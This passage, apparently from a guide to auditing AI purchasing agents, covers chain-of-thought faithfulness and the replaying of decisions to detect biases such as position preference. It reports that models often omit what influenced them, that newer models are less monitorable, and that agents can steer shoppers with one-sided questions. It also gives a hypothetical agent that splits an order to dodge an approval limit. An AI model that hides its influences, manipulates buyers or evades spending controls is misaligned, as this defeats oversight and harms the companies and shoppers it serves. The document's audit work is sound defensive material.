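*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the early experiments. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues attributed an answer to a supposed expert, or arranged the answers to example questions in a pattern. These cues shifted the models' answers but did not appear in their written reasoning. In 2025, a team at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning included an acknowledgement of it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1.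 In separate tests on a model that had learned in training to exploit hints, the reasoning included any mention of them less than 2% of the time.

Both of those models are now old, and Young's own study covers 12 open-weight models from nine developers. He asked each model 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds, for a total of 41,832 runs. In 10,276 of them, the model switched to the hinted answer. Its reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, but the rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently more faithful. The kind of hint mattered too:

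| Hint | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's hidden data contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The two hints that the models acknowledged least have close equivalents in purchasing. A record that the company bought from A last time resembles the supposed earlier answer, and an endorsement in a product listing resembles the professor's opinion. Exam questions differ from purchases, so the percentages may not apply to purchasing. Still, an auditor should not expect an agent to mention an influence just because it was strong.

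An auditor also can't discount an agent's reasons by one fixed percentage. Young's acknowledgment rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure. He suggests the rate may be higher because his hints were more explicit, he counted acknowledgments more generously, and the model may have changed. Judging the same 10,276 cases differently raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

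#### The final explanation leaves out more than the reasoning

For most customers, who see only the final explanation, a comparison of the two texts matters more. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both the reasoning and the final answer for words related to the hint, such as "professor". He covered 10,506 cases from almost the same set:

| Hint appears in the reasoning | Hint appears in the final answer | Share of cases |
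|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 32.4% |
| Yes | No | 55.4% |
| No | Yes | 0.5% |
| No | No | 11.8% |

The final answers alone showed no sign of the hint in 67% of cases, compared with 12% for the full reasoning. In an extreme case, none of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers mentioned the hint, although 93% of its reasoning did. Counting words is crude, because a model can mention a professor and then dismiss the professor's view. A short exam answer also has less room for reasons than a purchase justification. But the gap is large enough that a company should keep the reasoning if it can get it. Young did not test summaries, so it is unclear how often they would mention the hint.

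For one of the six hints, Young added no words and only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, much as a supplier search might put A first. This swayed only 186 answers, and in about 38% of those, neither text contained any of the words he searched for. An agent that favours the first supplier listed has no endorsement or earlier order to mention, and may leave no written sign of the preference.

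The model's internal activations may reveal more. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained small programs called probes to detect from a model's activations whether it had used a hint. Probes using activations from before the model had written any reasoning did as well as an AI reviewer that read all of the reasoning, and probes using activations from afterwards did better. To use this method, a company would need to run the model itself and supply examples in which the company knew what had influenced the model's choice, so few purchasers could use it today.

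Newer models may also be harder to check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it is harder for others to detect misbehaviour from its reasoning. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than the company's earlier models, though still legible.

### When written reasoning is useful evidence

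Other researchers are more positive, partly because they test instead whether an explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do next. An explanation can do this even if it leaves something out. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other AI models tried to predict a model's answers to related questions, with and without its explanation. The explanations raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and, for the best models, corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations also helped people, although the size of the benefit depended on how the researchers constructed the related questions.

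Cherep and colleagues found similar evidence in shopping. They had an AI model list the factors that agents mentioned in their reasoning and notes. These largely matched the factors that changed the agents' choices in experiments that altered ratings, prices and seller claims. The researchers still consider the experiments more reliable than what the agents wrote.

This makes the agent's stated reasoning a good way for an auditor to choose which orders to examine more closely. The reasoning is not enough to establish why the agent made a particular purchase, because even the best explanations left about two-thirds of the wrong predictions uncorrected.

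The two positions are easier to reconcile if we ask whether the model needed the text to reach its answer. Davies and Bearman make this need a condition for monitoring a model through its reasoning. If a task has more steps than the model can complete internally, the model has to write down intermediate results and build on them, so an error in the text is likely to affect the answer. If the model could have answered immediately, the text may be a justification that had no influence on the choice. Young describes experiments from 2023 that fit this account. Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and found that the effect on the answers varied considerably from task to task.

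In a hypothetical order for 500 gaskets, Supplier D charges $4.10 each, plus 6% duty and $180 for freight, for a total of $2,353. Supplier E charges $4.60 each with everything included, or $2,300. In its stated reasoning, the agent leaves out the duty, calculates $2,230 for D and picks D. This reasoning credibly explains the error, because omitting the duty makes D appear cheaper than E. The auditor can recommend a fix, such as a tool that calculates the full cost.

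Choosing the cartridges required no such calculation. Buecheler and colleagues had models recommend one of two similar headphones or coffee machines by answering only "Left" or "Right". The models could choose without writing any reasoning, and sellers' claims still influenced them. If an agent writes a paragraph of reasoning before a choice that simple, the paragraph may not have affected the choice.

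| Purchase | Does the model probably need to write out its reasoning? | Value of the reasoning as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One of three near-identical cartridges | No | Weak |
| Headphones with a "best-seller" label | No | Weak |
| Parts from five suppliers with different duties, discounts and currencies | Often | Useful, especially for finding errors |
| Deliveries scheduled around stock levels and a production plan | Often | Useful, especially for finding errors |
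| A long comparison that ends in a near-tie | For the comparison, but not for the final pick | Useful for the shortlist, weak for the winner |

These categories will shift as models improve. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI as saying that the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete without written reasoning "is greatly expanded". Such a model may already be able to do the gasket calculation internally. A company can test this by running a set of similar purchases with the reasoning switched off. If the choices stay just as good, the model did not need the written reasoning. Anthropic allows reasoning to be switched off on Claude Haiku 5.5 but not on Claude Opus 5.5.

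### What a reason can support in an audit file

A contradiction between the agent's stated reason and its decision trace is itself a finding. If the two agree, the auditor can report only that the check found no contradiction.

| Result of the check | What to record |
|---|---|
| The trace does not contain the cited fact | Finding: unsupported reason |
| The cited fact was false | Finding: false reason, and whether the error came from the agent or the supplier |
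| The criterion picks another supplier | Finding: contradicted reason, cause unknown |
| The criterion fits several suppliers equally well | The reason does not explain the choice |
| The facts are true and the criterion picks the chosen supplier | No contradiction found, cause not established |

A purchase may still be good when the evidence contradicts the agent's stated reason for it. If A had been slower than B but much cheaper, the order might have served the company well despite the false explanation. The auditor should judge the purchase by the offers and report the false explanation separately, because managers may rely on such explanations when they approve other orders.

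Reasoning that reveals a breach deserves more weight than reasoning that defends a choice. Suppose the agent wrote in its trace for the $9,000 machine part that two orders of $4,500 would not need approval. Together with the two orders, that sentence is strong evidence that the agent split the purchase to avoid the limit. The absence of such a sentence would prove nothing, because models often leave out what influenced them.

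The file should contain the reason the agent wrote when it made the choice. If the auditor asks in July why the agent chose A in May, the agent will write a new answer, which may differ from the original. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same input twice.

It is more useful to ask the agent what change would have made it choose B, because the auditor can test the answer by making that change. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested models of different sizes on questions of this kind and found that the larger ones more often named a change that did alter their decision. It also found that one style of prompt made the explanations more like human ones but less faithful, so an auditor who asks the agent for a more convincing explanation may get a less accurate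 one.

Even a limited check could be worthwhile for the manufacturer. Suppose the agent overpaid the first-listed supplier in 3,000 orders, citing the lowest price in 600 and "reliable quality" in the other 2,400. The offers in the traces would contradict all 600 price claims but leave the quality claims unsupported. The check would find contradictions in only a fifth of the overpriced orders, but all of those would favour the supplier at the top of the list. That is a good reason to suspect that the list order influenced the agent's choices, which the auditor can test by rearranging the suppliers and rerunning the decisions.

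## Re-running decisions with changed inputs

The manufacturer's auditor suspects that the agent favours whichever supplier is at the top of the list. The auditor can confirm this by replaying decisions, which means running them again from their saved inputs, either unchanged or with one input altered. Anomaly detection cannot confirm it, because the agent's past purchases would contain the same bias, and the agent's stated reasons may not mention it.

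In the cartridge order, the saved list had supplier A first at $26, then B at $25 and C at $27. The auditor swaps A and B, leaves everything else unchanged and lets the agent choose again. If the agent now picks B, the order of the list may have determined the purchase. One such result could be chance, but the same result across hundreds of decisions would be hard to explain by chance. The test relies on the agent's choices, so the auditor doesn't have to read the model's weights or trust its explanations.

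### Setting up a replay

The procedure has five steps:

- Collect everything the agent had read before it chose, including the request, its instructions, the supplier list and the results of its tool calls.
- Load the same model version with the same settings.
- Run the decision several times without changes.
- Change one feature, such as the order of the suppliers, and run the decision the same number of times.
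- Compare how often the agent makes each choice with and without the change.

The auditor changes one input at a time because, if the order and the prices changed together, either could explain a different choice. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) studies add-ons for AI agents in the same way, comparing pairs of traces from the same model on the same task, one with the add-on and one without.

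A replay must not buy anything, so the auditor should replace the tools that place orders and make payments with dummies that record what the agent tried to send and return a made-up confirmation. The test system should hold no payment credentials, in case a dummy fails. The tool for messaging suppliers needs a dummy too, since the agent in the Davos case committed its user to paying 24,000 francs in a conversation.

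Supplier pages must come from saved copies, because a live page may show a new price. After a change, the agent may request something it didn't request the first time, such as C's delivery terms, and even a complete trace won't contain the result. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes two ways of handling this. Who&When Pro returns saved results and stops the run if an error occurs. Causal Agent Replay keeps the agent's recorded actions fixed up to a chosen step and lets it make new decisions from there. To test the effect of a list's order, the auditor would choose the step at which the agent receives the list. The auditor should also count the runs that stopped early, because the change may have had its largest effect in those.

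The same paper recommends that researchers measure how faithfully a replay reproduces the original conditions, rather than assume that it does. The manufacturer's auditor can do this by comparing the unchanged replays with the original decisions. If the agent chose the first supplier in 45% of the original decisions but only 20% of the unchanged replays, the replay lacks something that influenced the real purchases.

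A provider may also retire a model before the auditor can test it. The auditor can then replay past decisions only on the model's successor, which shows how the agent buys now but not why it made those decisions. The company should therefore run a standard set of replays while each version is still available, and keep the results. A company that uses an open-weight model can avoid the problem by keeping a copy of the model.

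### Separating an effect from chance

Suppose the agent picks A in seven of ten unchanged runs and B in the other three. If it picks B in a single run with a rearranged list, the auditor has learned almost nothing, because the agent picked B in 30% of the unchanged runs too.

Some models have settings that reduce this variation. The temperature controls how random the choice of words is, and the seed is the number from which the random choices start. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026), which tested whether agents favour items from particular sources, fixed both and checked whether open-weight models then gave the same response. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, used recent commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, and had no supported setting that would make their output repeatable. Without such a setting, the auditor has to run each decision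 repeatedly.

Two runs can differ for reasons other than the changed input. Besides randomness in the model, *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* lists hidden changes to the provider's platform and the scheduling of tool calls. If the auditor alternates runs with changed and unchanged inputs, instead of running all of one kind on Monday and the other on Friday, a platform change will affect both about equally.

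### Testing for a preference for the first supplier

The auditor takes 200 different purchase requests from the quarter and gives the agent four suppliers for each, in random order, all with the same price, delivery date and rating. If position made no difference, the agent would choose the supplier listed first about 50 times (25%). It does so 80 times (40%).

Here the z-score compares the observed share with the share expected by chance:

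*z* = (*s* − *p*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *s* is the observed share, *p* is the expected share and *n* is the number of decisions. The result is 0.15 / √(0.25 × 0.75 / 200), or about 4.9. An agent with no preference would produce a share this far from 25% about once in a million tests.

Smaller tests can easily miss the same preference:

| Decisions replayed | *z* if the agent picks the first supplier 40% of the time | Share of first picks needed for a *z* of 2 |
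|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.5 | 44% |
| 50 | 2.4 | 37% |
| 200 | 4.9 | 31% |
| 800 | 9.8 | 28% |

The formula treats every decision as separate evidence. Running 20 requests ten times each would provide less evidence than running 200 different requests, because one unusual product would count ten times. Buecheler and colleagues give a similar warning about their own tests of AI shoppers, which covered 113,472 trials but only six pairs of products in each of two categories.

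The auditor also has to count the choices by position, not by supplier. Shuffling puts each of the four suppliers first equally often, so an agent that always took the first offer would choose each supplier about 25% of the time, and the results by supplier would look fair.

#### From a preference to a loss

The 40% figure can't be converted directly into dollars because the four suppliers in the test charged the same price. To link the preference to the $90,000 overpayment, the auditor randomly selects 200 of the 3,000 overpriced orders and replays them with their real offers. Each order runs once unchanged and once with the cheapest acceptable offer moved to the top.

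Suppose the agent picks the more expensive supplier in 190 of the 200 unchanged runs and in 10 of the 200 rearranged ones. Moving the cheapest offer then changed the outcome in 180 of 200 cases, or 90%. If the sample is typical, the order of the list accounts for about $81,000 of the $90,000. Comparing the rearranged runs with the log, where all 200 orders went to the more expensive supplier, would have given 95%, which is too high because the agent had apparently picked the supplier by chance in a few of those orders.

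Buecheler and colleagues measured such preferences in money more directly, by raising the price of one of two otherwise identical products until the model stopped favouring it. Being listed first was worth at most 3.2% of the price for the most price-sensitive models, 14% for GPT-4o mini, and more than 80% for two models that were largely insensitive to price. The manufacturer's 4% overpayment is towards the low end of that range.

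### The ACES experiments

The most detailed published test of this kind is *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025), which uses a mock online shop called ACES (Agentic e-Commerce Simulator). The shop's page shows eight products in two rows of four. The agent receives a screenshot and a general request to choose something suitable for a typical person, then puts one product in the basket. The researchers used real Amazon listings from eight categories, including staplers, toothpaste and washing machines.

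The researchers generated 500 scenarios for each product category. In every scenario, they shuffled the products and randomly varied their prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels ("Sponsored", "Overall Pick" or "Only X Remaining"). They ran the scenarios with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The main analysis included between 3,756 and 3,953 of the 4,000 scenarios for each model.

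Several features changed at once, so the researchers needed a way to separate their effects. They used a conditional logit, a standard statistical model of choice. It gives each product a score:

*V* = position + labels + *a* × ln(price) + *b* × rating + *c* × ln(reviews) + product

"Position" adds a number for the row and a number for the column. "Product" is a constant for the product's own appeal, and ln is the natural logarithm. The probability that the agent chooses product *j* from the eight is:

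P(*j*) = exp(*V*ⱼ) / (exp(*V*₁) + exp(*V*₂) + … + exp(*V*₈))

Here exp(*x*) means 2.718 to the power *x*. A computer finds the numbers that best fit the choices the agent made. Because the researchers had assigned every feature at random, each number estimates that feature's own effect:

| Feature | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row (compared with bottom row) | 1.224 | 1.045 | 0.344 |
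| First column (compared with fourth) | −0.297 | 1.122 | −0.264 |
| Second column (compared with fourth) | 0.557 | 0.019 | −0.742 |
| Third column (compared with fourth) | 0.416 | −0.013 | 0.162 |
| "Sponsored" | −0.135 | −0.248 | −0.263 |
| "Overall Pick" | 1.060 | 0.802 | 1.897 |
| "Only X Remaining" | −0.076 | −0.105 | −0.342 |
| ln(price) | −1.623 | −1.612 | −2.190 |
| Rating | 4.913 | 8.300 | 5.388 |
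| ln(number of reviews) | 0.415 | 0.739 | 0.501 |

GPT-4.1's value of 1.122 for the first column means that moving a product there from the fourth column multiplied its odds of being chosen by exp(1.122), or about 3.1. Odds are the chance that the agent chooses the product divided by the chance that it doesn't. A product with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying those by 3.1 gives a chance of about 25%, not 31%.

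The estimates imply that, given eight identical products, GPT-4.1 would choose the top-left one 37% of the time and the bottom-right one 4% of the time. An agent with no position preference would choose each one 12.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 also favoured the top row but preferred the middle columns, so an auditor who tested only the top-left position would have underestimated its bias.

Most purchasing agents read lists from other software, not screenshots, so Allouah and colleagues repeated the test with a plain text list of eight products. Claude Sonnet 4's odds of choosing a product were 7.5 times as high when it was listed first as when it was listed last, and GPT-4.1's were 2.9 times as high. Gemini 2.5 Flash's odds were highest for the product listed third, at twice those for the product listed last.

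Labels also affected the choice. "Overall Pick", which the shop awards, raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 24% with Claude Sonnet 4, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. "Sponsored" lowered it to between 8% and 9%. An advertisement could still benefit the seller, because it often moves the product higher on the page. For GPT-4.1, the gain from being in the top row was about four times the loss from the "Sponsored" label, measured on the table's scale.

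#### Missing the cheapest or best-rated product

Position and labels affect choices between products that differ in many ways, where people could disagree about the best one. The researchers also ran tests with a single right answer. All eight products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or had a slightly higher rating. The figures are the share of trials in which the agent chose a different product:

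| Model | One product 1% cheaper | One product 10% cheaper | One product rated 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

An agent that chose at random would fail 87.5% of the time. Each company's newer models generally did better than its older ones, though Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on ratings than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which failed 6.7% of the time. In some failures, the agent treated all the products as identical in its explanation. In others, it noticed the better offer but dismissed it, for example as a pricing error or as too small a saving to matter.

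This kind of test is useful to the manufacturer because one answer is clearly wrong. If the agent pays $26 for a cartridge when an identical one costs $25 on the same terms, "reliable quality" doesn't justify the extra dollar.

#### Telling the agent to ignore position

When Allouah and colleagues instructed the agent not to let position influence it, the effect of position shrank only a little. On the screenshot, the top row's advantage fell from 3.5 times the odds to 2.8 for Claude Sonnet 4, from 2.9 to 2.7 for GPT-4.1, and from 1.9 to 1.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

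Adding that the user was price sensitive worked better. With the text list, GPT-4.1's preference for first place became too small to distinguish from zero. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 7.5 times the odds to 3.2 times, which is still a large bias. So the manufacturer would probably gain more by telling its agent to take the cheapest acceptable offer than by telling it to ignore the order. It could also have the search tool list the cheapest acceptable offer first, so that any remaining preference for first place saves money. The auditor should run the replay again after either change.

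#### When the model changes

While the researchers were writing up their results, Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The preview had slightly favoured the bottom row, but the official release clearly favoured the top row, with odds 1.8 times as high. One product's share of purchases fell by almost 26 percentage points, although the product had not changed.

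A model's behaviour can also change while its version name stays the same. The researchers ran the main experiment in early August 2025 and again in late September. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 barely changed, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the effect of being in the top row on a product's odds of being chosen rose from 1.4 times to 1.9 times. A company that replays decisions only when the version name changes would have missed this, so running the standard set monthly is safer.

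Detecting a change between two versions of the agent takes more replays than detecting a preference in one, because both versions' results vary by chance. If the old version picks the first supplier in 40% of 200 decisions and the new one does so in 33% of 200, *z* is only about 1.5. With 800 decisions each, the same difference gives a *z* of about 2.9.

### Newer models and simulated markets

Newer models have since replaced the three tested in the main ACES experiment, and the tests published in 2026 use different designs. Position effects still appear in those tests, but not in every model and not always in the same direction.

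*Advertising to Agents* (2026) asked models to choose between two software tools. With identical descriptions, OpenAI's nano and mini models chose a tool 72 percentage points more often when it came first. In a related test with neutral descriptions, Claude favoured the second tool, choosing the first only 21% of the time. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026), coding agents that had to pick an outside service chose one affiliated with the model's own developer in 67% of cases when it was listed first and 30% when it was listed last. When the researchers ran the agents on different software, the figures were 53% and 27%, so the surrounding program also affects the size of the preference. An auditor should therefore replay decisions with the agent the company uses, not only with the underlying model.

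Position seems to matter most when the agent has little other reason to prefer one product. GPT-4o chose the first of two products in 56% of all trials run by Buecheler and colleagues, but in about 65% of those where the sellers' claims had little influence. *Advertising to Agents* found the same tendency. An agent is therefore more likely to choose by position among near-identical cartridges than among machines that differ greatly in price and quality.

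*Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (2026) reports contrary results for small models that chose a working policy after reading ranked evidence. Selecting evidence that favoured office work changed 34 of 50 decisions by Llama 3.2-3B, but reordering the same evidence had no clear effect. A Gemma 4 model made the same choice in all 300 trials. For purchases, this suggests testing changes to which suppliers are listed as well as to their order.

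#### The first offer to arrive

Being first in a list is different from being first to reply. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market created at Microsoft in which customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, and made simulated payments.

When three businesses were identical, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position in the search results about equally often. The small model Qwen3-4B chose the third result 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors. But every model strongly favoured the first business to send a proposal, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. The reported advantage of a fast reply was 10 to 30 times, but it was only about 4.5 times for GPT-4.1 with contractors, which chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third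 13%.

An auditor who only rearranged the search results would have missed the leading models' bias toward the first offer they receive. If the manufacturer's agent asks suppliers for quotations, the replay has to deliver the saved quotations one at a time and in a different order. Presenting them all together would remove the delay that may lead the agent to accept the first.

The number of options can matter too. When the agents received 100 search results instead of three, the total benefit to restaurant customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better with more. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. A purchasing agent with access to more suppliers may make worse purchases. The auditor can check for this by replaying decisions with shorter lists.

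### Steering a purchase through questions

An agent can also influence a purchase through the questions it asks the buyer before it compares any offers. Li tested this in September 2026 with simulated shoppers. Each case had a shopper with fixed private preferences and two products scored on three attributes. GPT-6 Sol asked one question, and the shopper answered truthfully. In a separate session, the same model was given the question and answer, but no information about sponsors, and recommended a product.

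In one example, two pairs of headphones have equal battery life, but pair B is more comfortable and pair A is better on another attribute. The agent asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper who cares mostly about A's advantage cannot say so, and truthfully answers "comfort". The agent then recommends B, the worse choice for that shopper.

Li compared three sets of instructions over 40 cases:

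| Instruction to the model when it asks the question | Sponsored product recommended |
|---|---|
| Ask about a useful difference | 40% |
| The platform benefits from the sponsored product, but stay helpful | 40% |
| Ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's | 70% |

The one-sided questions left the shopper worse off in 12 cases and better off in none. Another AI model reviewed 20 of those conversations and rated every recommendation as consistent with the visible evidence, though five were substantially worse for the shopper than the alternative. The one-sidedness showed up only on a separate measure of what the questions covered.

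The effect appeared only when Li explicitly told the agent to ask one-sided questions, and all the cases followed one template, so the experiment doesn't suggest that real shopping agents do this. To check whether one does, an auditor has to start the replay before the question, move the sponsorship from one product to the other, and see whether the question changes. If the auditor keeps the buyer's original answer and replays only the choice of product, every run will contain the same one-sided question and the agent will look fair.

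### Replaying the manufacturer's other faults

Replay can also help to explain faults that other tests have already found:

| Fault | Input to change | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Split order for the $9,000 machine part | Raise the approval limit from $5,000 to $10,000 | The agent places one order |
| Duplicate order | Make the dummy order tool withhold its confirmation | The agent orders again |
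| Order to a removed supplier | Replace the agent's copy of the list with the current one | The agent chooses another supplier |
| Purchase with no log entry | None, unless a trace survives | Not testable |

These replays are more useful for repairing the agent than for finding faults. The manufacturer's log contains only eight split orders, so 200 randomly chosen decisions would probably include none of them.

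### Limits of replay

A replay tests only the features that the auditor changes. The agent might ignore the order of the suppliers but favour long product descriptions or familiar brands, and shuffling the list would not reveal either preference. Testing many features makes false positives more likely. If the auditor tests 20 features that have no effect and treats any *z* above 2 or below −2 as an effect, there is roughly a 60% chance that at least one will appear to matter. The auditor should decide in advance which features to test, require a larger *z* in either direction when there are many, and repeat any surprising result on new cases.

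The saved cases may also differ from future ones. A preference measured on filters and gloves may be weaker for machine parts, where the offers differ more. The purchase log also omits requests that the agent refused or abandoned, so a sample from the log provides little evidence about them. The auditor can draw cases from every product category and add requests that did not lead to an order.

A replay can show that the order of the list changed the agent's choices, but not why. The model may have a general tendency to pick the first item. The company's instructions may tell the agent to stop at the first acceptable offer, or the software may cut off the end of long lists. The agent may also treat the order as information, which would be reasonable if the supplier search normally put the most reliable suppliers first. Each explanation requires a different fix. The auditor can test some of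 them with further replays, for example by removing the instruction or shortening the list.

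## Investigating flags and sampling the purchases that were not flagged

The manufacturer's anomaly detector flagged 259 orders, of which about 19 are faulty. The auditor has to find those 19, work out what went wrong and stop it from happening again. About five of the 11,741 orders that were not flagged are also faulty, so the auditor needs a way to estimate what the detector missed.

### Finding the cause of a flag

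Suppose the detector flags an order for 180 filter cartridges at $26 each, or $4,680, because the usual order is for 30. The auditor first checks the log against the supplier's invoice and the goods-received note. If both documents show 30 cartridges, the agent bought the usual quantity and the log is wrong.

If they also show 180, the auditor rebuilds what the agent saw when it placed the order, as for a replay. A complete trace and the model version provide most of the evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) also recommends keeping details of each tool's state before, during and after its use. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) adds the agent's memory, the notes some agents keep between tasks. A supplier's false claim could enter the memory in January and influence an order in September. A company that kept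 its logs for only six months would no longer have the January logs.

The auditor can then assign a cause. The same order could have any of five:

| What the auditor finds | Cause |
|---|---|
| The request was for 30, the stock figures and offers were correct, and the agent ordered 180 | Agent error |
| The supplier's page falsely claimed a minimum order of 180 | Misleading supplier content |
| The request was for "30 for the six machines", which could mean 30 in total or 30 each | Unclear mandate |
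| The stock system showed no cartridges when 150 were on the shelf | Faulty data |
| The maintenance team asked for 180 because it had planned a shutdown | Legitimate exception |

Here the team had planned a shutdown, so the order is one of the 240 or so that the detector flagged wrongly.

A trace may contain several errors. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studied 170 failed agent runs and attributed each failure to the earliest error from which the agent did not recover. By this rule, if an agent misreads the stock level and corrects itself, but then believes a false minimum order and never recovers, the cause is its belief in the false minimum.

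These results suggest that companies should check their own requests before blaming the agent. In 13 of 39 failed runs by a retail customer-service agent, the main cause was missing information in the user's request. None of the 44 failures by a general web and file agent had that cause, so the proportion depends heavily on the kind of work the agent does. The retail agent also ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

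Software can suggest where a run went wrong, but it is often mistaken. The method in *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), using its best-performing language model, identified the exact faulty step in 52.7% of failed runs in one collection and 80.3% in another, where researchers had planted the errors. It named the correct type of error in at most 41% of the runs with planted errors. *VERSE* (2026) reports on another method, tested on 1,354 runs with a planted error. Its first choice of error type was correct in 62.0% of them, and it found the exact step in 36.9%.

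These tests used only runs that had failed. Most of the manufacturer's flagged orders are sound, and a tool designed to explain failures may mark a step as the cause in an order where nothing went wrong. The auditor should therefore confirm that an order is faulty before using such a tool to find the cause.

*TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that treats the suggested cause as a hypothesis and opens the agent's actual instructions and data before recommending a change. This check raised the system's accuracy from 33% to 83% in deciding whether to add missing content or update existing content. Similarly, if a purchasing agent applied an old approval limit, the auditor should open the policy file to see whether it contains the old limit or none at all.

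### Correcting the cause and finding other affected orders

The right correction depends on the cause, and so does the way to test it:

| Cause | Correction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Agent error | Change the instructions or tools, or give the step to ordinary software | Replay the faulty decisions and a set of sound ones |
| Misleading supplier content | Check the claim against another source, and restrict the supplier if the deception was deliberate | Replay with the claim removed, then with new false claims |
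| Unclear mandate | Rewrite the mandate and date the new version | Ask two people to apply it separately to the same past orders, then replay them |
| Faulty data | Correct the data and the process that updates it | Change an entry in a test system and time how long the agent's copy takes to update |
| Legitimate exception | Leave the agent alone, and record the exception or adjust the detector | Run the adjusted detector on known faults to check that it still flags them |

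The replays need to include sound decisions because a correction can cause new faults. Telling the agent never to order more than 30 cartridges would prevent an accidental order for 180, but it would also block the order for the shutdown. Corrections can also fail. In Zhao and colleagues' test on 60 simulated conversations, 82% of the fixes worked from start to finish.

Once the auditor knows the cause of a problem, a program can search for every other order it may have affected. If the agent ordered from a removed supplier on 20 May because it was using a list saved on 1 May, the program should retrieve every order based on that saved list. If the cause was a false claim on a supplier's page, the program should retrieve every decision in which the agent read that page.

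An investigation that stops at one payment can miss a much larger loss. GAO's *Governmentwide Purchase Cards* (2008) describes a US Department of Agriculture employee who paid more than $642,000 to a live-in boyfriend over six years. The department learned of the payments from a whistleblower. If a reviewer had questioned any of them and then searched for others to the same person, the scheme might have ended years earlier.

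The auditor should count orders found through such a search separately from those the detector flagged, because adding them to the detector's total would overstate its detection rate.

### How many hours the reviews take

Reviewing the 259 flags at 15 minutes each takes one person about 65 hours, or eight working days. That is about 3.4 hours for each faulty order found.

The assumed 15 minutes may be too short for the faulty orders. Barke and colleagues' reviewers spent an average of 20 to 24 minutes on each failed run because they had to identify every error as well as the decisive one. If the 19 faulty orders took 22 minutes each and the rest took 15, the total would rise only to 67 hours. If every flag took 22 minutes, the total would be 95 hours. Testing corrections and searching for related orders would take additional time.

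The auditor should start with the orders whose return or dispute deadlines are closest, then work through the rest in order of value. It is also worth having a second person review about 30 of the dismissed flags without seeing the first reviewer's conclusions. If the two reviewers often disagree, the count of 19 is unreliable.

### Why the unflagged purchases need a random sample

In a random sample of the unflagged orders, every order has the same chance of selection, so the auditor can use the share of faults in the sample to estimate the fault rate among all 11,741. The auditor could instead pick out orders that look suspicious, but the share of faults among those would not apply to the other orders.

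Such a sample will probably miss faults as rare as the manufacturer's. Each faulty order has a 300 in 11,741 chance of being in a sample of 300, or about 2.6%. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the five is:

1 − (1 − 300 / 11,741)⁵ ≈ 12%

The auditor would spend 75 hours on the sample and, seven times out of eight, find nothing. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five, the auditor would need to sample about 5,300 orders.

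A clean sample still limits how many faults there could be. If a share *r* of the orders is faulty, a randomly chosen order is sound with probability 1 − *r*, and all *n* orders in a sample are sound with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *r* at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For small values of *r*, this is close to 3 / *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A clean sample of 300 therefore gives an upper limit of about 1%:

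| Orders sampled, none faulty | 95% upper limit | Faulty orders that could remain | Hours at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 572 | 15 |
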